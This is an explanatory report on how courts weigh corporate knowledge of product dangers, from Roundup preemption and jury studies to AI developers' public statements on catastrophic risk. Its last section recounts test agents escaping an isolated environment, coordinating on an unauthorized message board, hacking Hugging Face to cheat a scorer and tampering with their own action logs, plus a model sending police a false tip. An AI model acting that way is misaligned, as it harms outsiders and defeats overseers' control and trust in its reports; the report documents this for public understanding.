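John Durnell blamed about 20 years of Roundup use for his non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. In 2023 a St. Louis jury awarded him $1.25 million in compensation on his failure-to-warn claim but rejected his claims of negligence and defective design, according to Ballotpedia's *Monsanto Company v. Durnell*. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Monsanto Company v. John L. Durnell* (2026) and sent the case back to Missouri.

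On June 25, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the federal pesticide statute preempts state failure-to-warn claims over Roundup's lack of a cancer warning (Hjelmaas, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The statute forbids states to impose labeling requirements that differ from the federal ones. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that a manufacturer must use the label the EPA approved, so a state jury cannot hold it liable for omitting a cancer warning the EPA did not require. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that the relevant federal requirement is the statute's general ban on misleading or inadequate labels, and that Missouri's law imposed the same requirement.

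This protects Monsanto far better than the genuine-dispute argument did. A company that pleads scientific disagreement must still explain its emails, but after *Durnell* a judge can dismiss the failure-to-warn claim before a jury sees them. The majority thought that the EPA could deal with new evidence through citizens' petitions, its own power to monitor pesticides, and the manufacturer's duty to report what it learns. That last safeguard depends on the manufacturer, and Monsanto never gave the EPA Parry's reports. The Pilliods' regulatory expert thought that withholding them broke federal rules, while the company called it normal scientific practice.

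The decision concerns warnings, so it may not end every claim. A plaintiff might still argue that Monsanto should have used a less toxic surfactant, as manufacturers do in Europe, because that change would not require a different label. But Hjelmaas expects the ruling to block the main legal theory behind thousands of Roundup cases. Monsanto already had preliminary approval for a class settlement when the decision came, according to High Plains Journal's *High court sides with Monsanto on Roundup cancer warning label*. The scientific question remained open, and a month later The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) still described general disagreement about whether glyphosate kills people.

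### The rule that fits best

Neither the weight of scientific opinion nor IARC's ratings explain these results. Regulators supported Monsanto at least as strongly as they supported the talc company in *Echeverria*, yet only Monsanto paid. IARC had rated talc only "possibly" carcinogenic when the Missouri jury awarded $4.14 billion.

A better rule is to judge a company by what it did with the evidence. Under this rule, genuine scientific disagreement protects a company that knew no more than outside experts and left them free to investigate, but not one that withheld what it knew about its own product, avoided tests because it feared the results, or presented its own arguments as independent research. Honda's tests were inconclusive, and other researchers were free to run their own. In *Echeverria*, the evidence showed that the company criticized published studies on grounds that independent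 bodies shared. The jurors in *Ingham* saw evidence that the company chose a test because it would find less asbestos, and the jurors in *Pilliod* saw evidence that the company refused studies and helped write articles for others to sign.

*Pilliod* fits this rule worst. The rule covers the ghostwriting and Parry's unshared reports, but it is harder to apply to the missing mouse study. The EPA had asked for that study and knew that Monsanto had not done it, yet in 1991 it still decided that the evidence pointed away from cancer. Dozens of other studies followed, many of them outside Monsanto's control. Monsanto may have distorted the debate without being the main reason it stayed open. Nobody produced a document in which Monsanto's managers admitted to thinking that Roundup probably caused cancer. If the *Pilliod* majority had required proof of that belief, as the judges in *Echeverria* in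 effect did, it would have had great difficulty upholding the award.

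## Which internal documents prove knowledge, and how do jurors weigh them?

Plaintiffs need to prove that a company was aware of a danger and disregarded it, and they usually have to do so with papers that its employees wrote for other reasons. Test results and frank opinions are evidence that the company was aware of the danger, and plans to hide evidence or save money are evidence that the company disregarded it.

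### What each kind of document can prove

| Document | What jurors may infer | The innocent reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside study the company received | Someone there could have learned of the danger | Nobody important read it, or it concerned other people or higher doses | The medical abstracts that asbestos makers received in *Martin* |
| A private test result | The company knew something that outside experts did not | The result was preliminary or a fluke | Dow Corning's study of four dogs |
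| A statement that the danger is real | At least one insider believed it | The writer was junior or mistaken | The Reynolds chemist who found the evidence against smoking overwhelming |
| A decision to conceal evidence or avoid a test | The company expected the truth to hurt it | It feared bad publicity from a false alarm | The Sumner Simpson letters |
| A calculation of injuries against cost | The company foresaw injuries and accepted them | Every product carries some risk, and someone must decide how much to spend on reducing it | General Motors' 1973 memo on fuel fires |

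An outside study is weak evidence of knowledge by itself, because a company can receive a paper without anyone reading it or believing it. It becomes much stronger if someone there reacted to it. The handwritten note "dismiss/distract" in Wyeth's files proves that someone at Wyeth had noticed an unfavorable study and thought it needed an answer.

Private test results weaken the argument that experts disagreed, since those experts had not seen them. But the plaintiff's lawyers choose which results to emphasize. Suppose a company runs 20 studies of a harmless product, and each has a 5 percent chance of producing an alarming result by luck. The chance of at least one alarming result is 64 percent. Jurors therefore need to know how many studies were reassuring, and whether the company followed up on any alarming ones.

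A written statement of belief is the most direct evidence, but jurors still have to decide whether the belief was the company's or only an employee's. A company with thousands of employees will almost always have some who think a product is dangerous. The plaintiff has a stronger case if the warning reached someone who could act on it, though that person may have honestly disagreed. Managers at Pittsburgh Corning, for example, heard Ronald Francis's warnings about dust and thought he was an alarmist.

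Concealment is good evidence of bad faith but weaker evidence that someone believed the findings, because people also hide findings they think are wrong. Brown & Williamson's "doubt" memo has this limitation, as does a long series of mixed messages such as Dr. Grant's asbestos memos. The plaintiff's case is strongest when the documents include both an alarming result and a decision to hide it, as with the eye damage in Richardson-Merrell's rats.

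Calculations that put a dollar value on lives come closest to proving both awareness and disregard in a single document. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015), an economist's defense of such calculations, describes a General Motors memo by an engineer named Edward Ivey. Ivey estimated that at most 650 to 1,000 people a year died in accidents where fuel fires burned the bodies. He valued each life at $200,000 and concluded that preventing all such fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that a human death was "really beyond value".

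In 1999 a Los Angeles jury saw Ivey's memo and awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs' lawyers said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. Jurors told reporters that the company had valued life too lightly, and Viscusi agrees that its figure was too low. Using the $7 million that economists then thought appropriate for preventing a death, he calculates that the safer design was worth $77 per car. General Motors could therefore fairly defend doing the calculation, but not how it did it.

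### Getting the document before the jury

Courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it says is true, because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The federal rules make an exception for a party's own statements when its opponent offers them. For a company, these include what employees said about matters within their jobs while they worked there. The company has little basis to complain that it had no chance to question its own staff, and it can call them as witnesses to explain what they meant. Most states have a similar rule, though some limit it to employees with authority to speak for the company.

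Judges may also admit an outside consultant's letter to show that a company was warned of a risk. Dr. Parry's reports to Monsanto, for example, are evidence that the company had heard a warning about DNA damage, whether or not Parry was right. Judges can still exclude a document that would inflame jurors much more than inform them, and companies can usually withhold confidential legal advice.

Even an admissible document is of little use unless it matches the plaintiff's case. *What Juries Can't Do Well* (Hastie and Viscusi, 1998) describes an experiment whose jury instruction, drawn partly from Delaware law, allows punishment for recklessness only if the company was conscious of a particular danger and that same danger then caused the harm. The document must therefore date from before the company's decision, concern the same product or one similar enough to carry the same risk, and involve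 people exposed in roughly the way the plaintiff was. This last requirement is why asbestos insulators had trouble using reports about factory workers.

The most famous cost calculation in American product law fails this test. Ford compared $137.5 million in costs with $49.6 million in benefits for changes that would prevent fuel fires in *rollovers*. Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger in a Ford Pinto, was severely burned when another car hit it from behind. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the courts reduced to $3.5 million, and Ford's study became a symbol of corporate callousness. The study is some evidence of how Ford thought about burn deaths, each of which it valued at $200,000, but the plaintiffs had to prove in other ways that Ford knew the Pinto was dangerous in a rear-end collision.

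### Reading a memo after the accident

Jurors read every memo knowing that somebody was hurt. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, tested how much this matters. They showed people eligible for jury duty a videotaped summary about a railroad with a hazardous section of track. A third decided, before any accident, whether the railroad should obey an order to stop running trains there. The rest learned that an accident had happened and decided whether the railroad was liable for punitive damages.

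Hastie and Viscusi report that, among 277 citizens, 33 percent decided against the railroad when judging before the accident and 67 percent when judging afterward. Among 95 state judges who considered the same case on paper, the figures were 15 and 25 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups estimated nearly twice the probability of an accident when they knew that one had occurred, although the researchers had told them to judge from the point of view of someone before the accident.

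The amount of damage made almost no difference to whether citizens wanted to punish the railroad. The researchers told some that the accident had caused $240,000 in losses and others that it had caused $24 million, and about two-thirds of each group favored punishment. Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million, almost ten times the smaller loss. Hastie and Viscusi take this as a sign that jurors ignore costs and benefits, but a juror could reasonably answer that the accident might have been far worse.

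The experiment also has a design weakness, because stopping the trains and punishing the railroad are different decisions. Someone could sensibly let the trains run but make the company pay if its gamble failed. Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, reanalyzed the data and also objected that some participants were answering as jurors and others as private citizens, and that their answers differed. However, the researchers had varied the roles on purpose and still found a hindsight effect among the "jurors", though a slightly smaller one.

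Lempert also doubted that the data proved judges were less biased than jurors, and later evidence supports him. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes an experiment in which professional judges found negligence more often when they knew that harm had followed.

Exxon helped pay for Hastie and Viscusi's research while it was fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. That is a reason to check the results against other work, and the hindsight effect is well supported. In an earlier study by Kamin and Rachlinski, 24 percent of students would have hired a drawbridge operator as a precaution, but 57 percent of those who knew about an accident thought the city negligent for not hiring one. *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that warning participants about hindsight did not solve the problem. A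 review article, *Hindsight Bias* (2012), lists six studies that found the bias in judgments of defendants.

Most of this research concerns what a careful person *should* have foreseen. A dated memo that plainly predicts the accident leaves less room for hindsight bias, because jurors do not have to guess what its author foresaw. The bias is probably more dangerous with ambiguous documents, which can look like clear warnings once the harm has happened. The railroad experiment did not test this, because it varied what people knew about the accident, not what they read in the company's files.

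Scientific uncertainty could even make jurors harsher. Hastie and Viscusi point out that people would rather face a known risk of 2 in 1,000 than an even chance that the risk is either 1 or 3 in 1,000, although the average is the same. They predict that jurors will judge a company more severely for taking a risk nobody could measure. That is plausible, but it needs its own test, because disliking an uncertain risk to oneself is not the same as thinking a company reckless for running one.

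### Do jurors punish the calculation itself?

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, asked almost 500 people eligible for jury duty about a carmaker that had decided against a safer electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages and learned that the victims' families had already received $800,000 in compensation. Each group then read a different account of how the company had made its decision. A sequel with 206 people added two more versions. Viscusi's 2015 article gives these results:

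| What the company did | Favored punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis and thought the risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million, as the federal safety agency did | No lower | $10 million |
| Ignored an engineer's analysis | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained how similar studies had improved its cars | 76% | $1 million |

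The company that used the government's $3 million figure faced a median award ten times that of the company that did no analysis. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated $3 million as a starting point they had to exceed to send a message. It is less certain that analysis made people more likely to punish. The abstract of the 2000 paper reports an increase, but the 2015 article describes no change in likelihood when the company used the $800,000 figure.

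The first row is the most worrying for a company that pleads ignorance, because the carmaker had calculated nothing and sincerely thought the danger was minor, yet 85 percent of participants favored punitive damages. Under the Pennsylvania and Maryland rules, a company that did not appreciate the danger should escape them. Avoiding the calculation reduced the award but did little to protect the company from being punished at all.

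The last row suggests that a good explanation can undo most of the damage from an analysis. Only about a hundred people read that version, so its nine-point advantage over making no analysis could be due to chance. Jurors who read the explanation also learned that the company had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money, which is a good reason to think better of the company.

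*Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004) criticized a larger group of punitive damages experiments, including Viscusi's, for giving participants far less information than real jurors hear. Participants typically read a short summary, often one that favored the plaintiff, and many decided alone. A real defendant can also propose a lower figure, which other experiments have found reduces awards. The $10 million median is therefore a poor guide to what a jury would award after a trial. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun found Viscusi's result unsurprising, given the anger over the Pinto, but he thought the data too modest to justify taking punitive damages away from juries.

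A fuller mock trial reflected better on jurors. In a case modeled on asbestos, the defendants had knowingly concealed a product's fatal hazard. The researchers varied how strongly the evidence linked the product to the plaintiff's illness but kept the evidence of concealment the same. Michael Saks, one of the researchers, told Vidmar that stronger evidence of causation increased neither the likelihood nor the size of a punitive award. These jurors seem to have judged the defendants' conduct separately from whether the product had made the plaintiff ill.

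### Do jurors apply the higher standard of proof?

The clear-and-convincing standard should protect a company whose files are ambiguous, but only if jurors apply it. Kagehiro and Stanton began testing whether jurors apply such standards in 1985, by comparing legal definitions of the standards of proof with numerical ones. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, Kagehiro's 1990 review of such studies, reports that verbal definitions did not have the intended effect on verdicts. When the instructions gave the required probability as a number, people found for the plaintiff less often as the standard rose.

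Woody and Greene (2012), in *Jurors' Use of Standards of Proof in Decisions about Punitive Damages*, tested how jurors decide punitive claims. Mock jurors read summaries of two injury trials and received one of three standards of proof, expressed either in words or as a number. They were as likely to hold the defendant liable under "beyond a reasonable doubt" as under a preponderance of the evidence. Expressing the standard as a number made almost no difference.

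Studies find fairly consistently that a verbal instruction does little, but they conflict on whether numbers help. Deliberation might help, because one juror can remind the others of the standard. But the court decisions fit the experiments, since in *Godwin* and *Echeverria* judges, not jurors, found that the proof fell short.

In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors, who made especially large errors about big but unlikely losses. Judges are not necessarily better at setting punitive awards, however. In *Punitive damage decision making* (2002), trial judges and citizens used much the same information to set awards, and both groups considered potential as well as actual harm.

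### Should a company stop writing things down?

If written estimates lead to larger awards, a cautious lawyer might tell engineers not to make any. Viscusi thinks something like this happened at General Motors. Detroit's carmakers made detailed safety calculations in the 1970s and 1980s, and plaintiffs used them in court. By 2014 General Motors was recalling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting the power and disabling the airbags. Viscusi found no sign in the public record that the company had ever estimated how many people the switch would kill.

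The company had estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million. It later attributed 13 deaths to the switch. At the government's value of $9.1 million per life, preventing those deaths would have been worth $118 million, so by the company's own count, the benefit of a recall would have exceeded its estimated cost. The administrator of the company's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims by January 2015.

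In a confidential memo, General Motors told staff which words to avoid in reports. The list included "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "deathtrap" and "you're toast". In another, the company discouraged its drivers from writing comments such as "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen". Officials classified the ignition problem as a matter of customer convenience.

The memos are good evidence that fear of lawsuits affected how employees wrote about danger, but weaker evidence that it stopped them from calculating risks. Viscusi concedes that the link between litigation and the company's safety culture is "not known". The lack of public calculations doesn't show that employees stopped making them, since a company that feared lawsuits might still calculate risks and keep the results confidential through its lawyers. Nobody has shown how often companies abandon safety studies for fear of lawsuits.

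How strong the incentive should be depends partly on how often juries punish product makers. Vidmar reports that Florida's state courts averaged about 23 punitive awards a year from 1989 to 1998, with slightly more than 7 percent of them in product cases, or fewer than two a year. But a very large award can frighten an industry even if it is rare, and those figures leave out cases that companies settled because they feared such an award.

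A company that discourages people from recording their suspicions makes it harder to prove that anyone had them. The usual objection is that silence is dangerous too, because a court may treat it as willful blindness. The case law offers some support for this, since John Crane and Monsanto both lost punitive claims after leaving important tests undone, but in both cases there was other evidence that the company had reason to worry. We can't tell from reported cases how often discouraging such records protects a company, because one that left no trace of its suspicions may never face a punitive claim.

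A policy of silence is also hard to carry out. General Motors' list of forbidden words was itself a document, and federal regulators attached it to their 2014 settlement with the company. Silence also deprives a company of evidence it might need. Pittsburgh Corning escaped punishment in *Godwin* partly because its files recorded real reasons for doubt. A company with no record of its reasoning has to rely on what its managers say years later, when they have an obvious motive to remember being reassured.

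Viscusi would change the incentive by protecting some cost-benefit analyses. The plaintiff could not introduce an analysis if the company had followed federal methods, used the government's value for preventing a death, and found that the safety measure cost more than it was worth. The company could still introduce it. An analysis that favored the measure would get no protection if the company refused to adopt the measure. Ivey's memo would not have qualified, because its figure of $200,000 per life was far too low.

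The proposal works best for products such as cars, where accident records give a fairly good idea of the risk, and less well when the probability of harm is in dispute. Suppose a $100 million precaution would save 100 lives if a product is dangerous and none if it is safe. A company that puts the chance of danger at 5 percent expects to save five lives, worth $45.5 million at the government's figure, so the proposal protects its decision to do nothing. At 40 percent, the expected benefit is $364 million, and the proposal no longer protects that decision. The company would have a strong reason to choose the lower probability, and a court would still have to find out whether its managers believed it.

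## What have AI developers and outside experts said about the chance of catastrophe?

People who run or work for AI companies have often stated their fears in public, sometimes with numbers, whereas lawyers suing Philip Morris needed its internal papers to learn what its scientists thought about smoking. People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control. These estimates vary widely, partly because people disagree and partly because they are estimating different things.

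The most relevant statements come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose chief executive is Elon Musk.

### What surveys of researchers found

In a 2023 survey that is still often quoted, the research group AI Impacts polled 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In one question, it asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to JLW Newsletter (2026). About half the respondents answered less than 5 percent, but some gave very high numbers, which raised the mean.

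In another question, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, would exist at some point, and divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", as worded on Manifold's prediction-market page *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*. That category covers more than extinction, and the question leaves out the chance that nobody ever builds such machines.

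According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group asked every respondent about such outcomes in two ways, using four differently worded questions in all. The median was 5 percent on three of them and 10 percent on the fourth. AI Impacts considers these answers similar and the finding robust. That is fair if the issue is whether researchers take the danger seriously, but less so if the issue is how large the danger is, because one median is twice the others.

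Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a different complaint from critics, who say that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and violations of privacy. This argument is about what deserves attention, and it does not show that 5 percent is too high, because a real danger can also distract people from other harms.

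Newer surveys give very different impressions depending on what they ask and who answers. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports on a University College London survey that let researchers describe their worries in their own words. The 3 percent is a share of researchers, not a probability. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance might still name a problem they consider likelier, so this result and the 2023 median can both be right.

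The same article notes that only 21 percent of surveyed experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that an advanced AI would try to preserve itself and acquire resources because both would help it reach its main goal, whatever that was. People who know the theory tend to worry more. They may have learned something other researchers have missed, or they may have studied the theory because they were already worried.

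In February 2026, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey before a conference on existential risk. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25 percent, and a mean of 34 percent, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That median is five times the 2023 figure, but it does not prove that expert opinion has shifted, since most of these people presumably chose their field because they thought the danger was serious.

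### What executives and employees have said

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no probability. By signing, they agreed that the risk is worth reducing, which someone could believe whether they put it at 1 percent or 50 percent.

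Amodei went further in 2025, when he told Axios there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios repeated the remark in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, puts Amodei's p(doom) at between 10 and 25 percent and defines the term as the probability that AI destroys humanity. That definition is Nolan's, and the phrase Amodei used with Axios is much broader. It would also cover a pandemic that killed 100 million people, or a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever. If Amodei thought that 40 percent of the very bad outcomes involved extinction, his estimate for extinction would be 10 percent.

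Amodei's writing also suggests a broad view of the danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it was unclear whether humanity's social, political and technological systems had "the maturity to wield" the power that AI would give them, which is at least partly a worry about what people will do with AI.

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In September 2026 his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied publicly that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human.

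Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low and that his concern was superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic responded by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior people at AI developers were generally more worried, though he was describing other people's beliefs.

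The table compares four of the estimates.

| Who | Chance | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date in the main question |
| AI safety conference attendees, 2026 (median) | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | No date |
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | The death of all humans | Within a decade |

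Hubinger's estimate is lower than Amodei's but may be more alarming, because it is for the worst possible outcome within a short time.

Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, and that Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers build it without more robust alignment, and he said most people could then die. Someone who expects alignment to improve in time could agree with him and still think catastrophe unlikely.

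Several older quotations appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four nonprofits filed against the five developers in November 2026. The complaint is a useful collection, but its authors chose and trimmed the quotations to make a case, and some of them prove less than they seem to:

- **Altman.** In 2015 he said that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime. The second half makes it sound like a joke. In a blog post that February, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That is a serious statement, but it ranks the threats without saying how large any of them is. It also predates OpenAI. It proves that Altman knew of the possible danger before he helped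 found the company, not what he thinks the odds are now.
- **Musk.** He compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014 and said in 2023 that it could cause "civilization destruction". Neither remark contains a probability.
- **Mark Zuckerberg.** Meta's chief executive listed several concerns about superhuman AI. They included cyberattacks, biological risks and making sure that humanity "maintains control over superintelligence so it serves rather than endangers us". He acknowledged the danger but did not say how likely it was.
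- **Google DeepMind.** Its researchers wrote in a 145-page safety paper in 2025 that AI matching human abilities could plausibly arrive by 2030, and could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". This too is a claim about what is possible.

The complaint also says that the threat behind Amodei's 25 percent estimate includes a large-scale biological attack. Its source is a news report from July 2023, about two years before he gave that estimate to Axios. He may well have had such an attack in mind, but the report does not establish that he did.

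Some people think developers talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Hubinger wrote his post a few weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and Axios notes that many readers took it for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Marketing might explain a boast about how powerful AI will become, but it is a less convincing explanation for Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan for controlling such AI, because that admission is unlikely to appeal to investors.

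A fairer objection is that the estimates are hard to interpret. Axios points out that inside a lab, a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something that has never happened. A carmaker can calculate the rate of fuel fires from accident records, but no such records exist for superintelligence. Two people who both say 10 percent may have reached the number differently, one from a detailed argument and the other from a feeling that the chance is neither tiny nor overwhelming.

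### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must disclose their risks to investors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. Such a filing is more deliberate than a social media post, since the company's lawyers review it and investors can sue if it is misleading. Nolan reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. In those pages, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share this concern.

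Critics most often quote a passage about insurance, in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any one insurer could cover, and possibly more than "the insurance industry in the aggregate" could. In their complaint, the nonprofits cite the amended version of November 10 and describe the warning as made that week, but Nolan had already quoted it from the October filing.

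Anthropic was describing the size of a possible loss, not its likelihood. Insurers might also be unable to cover an asteroid strike on New York, which nobody expects. Still, the passage shows that Anthropic's management had considered a disaster too large for the company, or perhaps all insurers together, to cover.

Other passages describe more immediate problems. Anthropic warned that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which might make their alignment harder to measure. It also relies on its models for a growing share of its code and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

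Risk disclosures are imperfect evidence of what a company believes, because leaving out a danger that later hurts the share price could lead to a lawsuit, while listing too many does the company little harm. But critics of this filing mostly complain that Anthropic said too little. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it says little about risks to anyone other than investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". At least in the passages these writers discuss, the filing contains nothing as blunt as the statement in Hubinger's post that Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

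### When models broke into other companies' systems

Besides these opinions and forecasts, there has been an actual incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to.

OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which use computer tools to carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. They created an unauthorized message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for information on how OpenAI scored the test.

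Three outside researchers examined the break-in over six days at OpenAI's offices. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat. At least 20 percent of the agents studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent did so on a small scale. They were trying to fool an automated scorer that they thought would read those records, but OpenAI's scorer did not read them.

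OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw examples of both |
| June 26–27 | Took control of an internal software server | Staff traced a security alert to the test and the message board, and decided not to stop the test |
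| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| July 8–13 | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| July 19–21 | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to investigate. They made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 and announced it the next day |

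People at OpenAI therefore knew about the message board and the forbidden internet access about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. That is plausible in a large company, but OpenAI's own responders had identified the board on June 27. The warning had not reached the people who needed it, much as bad results in Richardson-Merrell's laboratory may never have reached its top managers. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, though it says so "with the benefit of hindsight".

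Hugging Face announced on July 16 that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI had been affected. OpenAI did not learn until four days later that the agents were its own.

Wijk and colleagues described several limits to their investigation. OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could remove nonpublic information from their report, although they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse, which is the most important question for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the records, although it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule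 out that it had misled them.

Nobody died, and the agents broke in to pass a test, not to hurt anyone. The break-in is therefore weak evidence about extinction, but it is strong evidence that capable agents can get around a developer's controls, cooperate without permission and harm outsiders before the developer notices. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation suggested its training had made the behavior more likely, because models had sometimes earned rewards after exploiting their test environment.

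In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during testing, Axios reported. Anthropic disclosed four such cases between July 30 and September 9. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. This explanation partly excuses the models but does little to excuse Anthropic, which had set up the tests. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in those cases, but it judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

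Anthropic could also be slow to notice problems with its models. In July, one of them sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

### Three separate disagreements

People who say "experts disagree about AI risk" may mean that experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible, how probable it is, or whether a particular precaution would help. An expert can be skeptical about one of these questions and not the others.

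Cal Newport, a computer scientist, is skeptical that AI will cause human extinction. His *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* argues that agents built on language models cannot by themselves become superintelligent, because the models' abilities are uneven and more limited than company press releases suggest. This argument has become harder to sustain as models have improved. Axios describes "breathtaking leaps" in a single year in their autonomy, hacking ability and usefulness in AI research. The argument also applies to only one way of building AI. Newport still expects powerful tools and unpredictable models to cause serious harm without superintelligence.

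In the statements above, no developer denies that a catastrophe is possible. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google DeepMind have all acknowledged some version of the danger, though not all of them meant extinction.

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ widely, and the disagreement is probably sincere. In the 2023 survey alone, many researchers put the chance below 5 percent and others put it far higher. The summer's incidents should change some of these estimates, but by how much depends on what a person already believed. Someone who doubted that agents could escape a company's controls has learned much more from the incidents than someone who expected escapes but thinks that no AI could defeat all of humanity.

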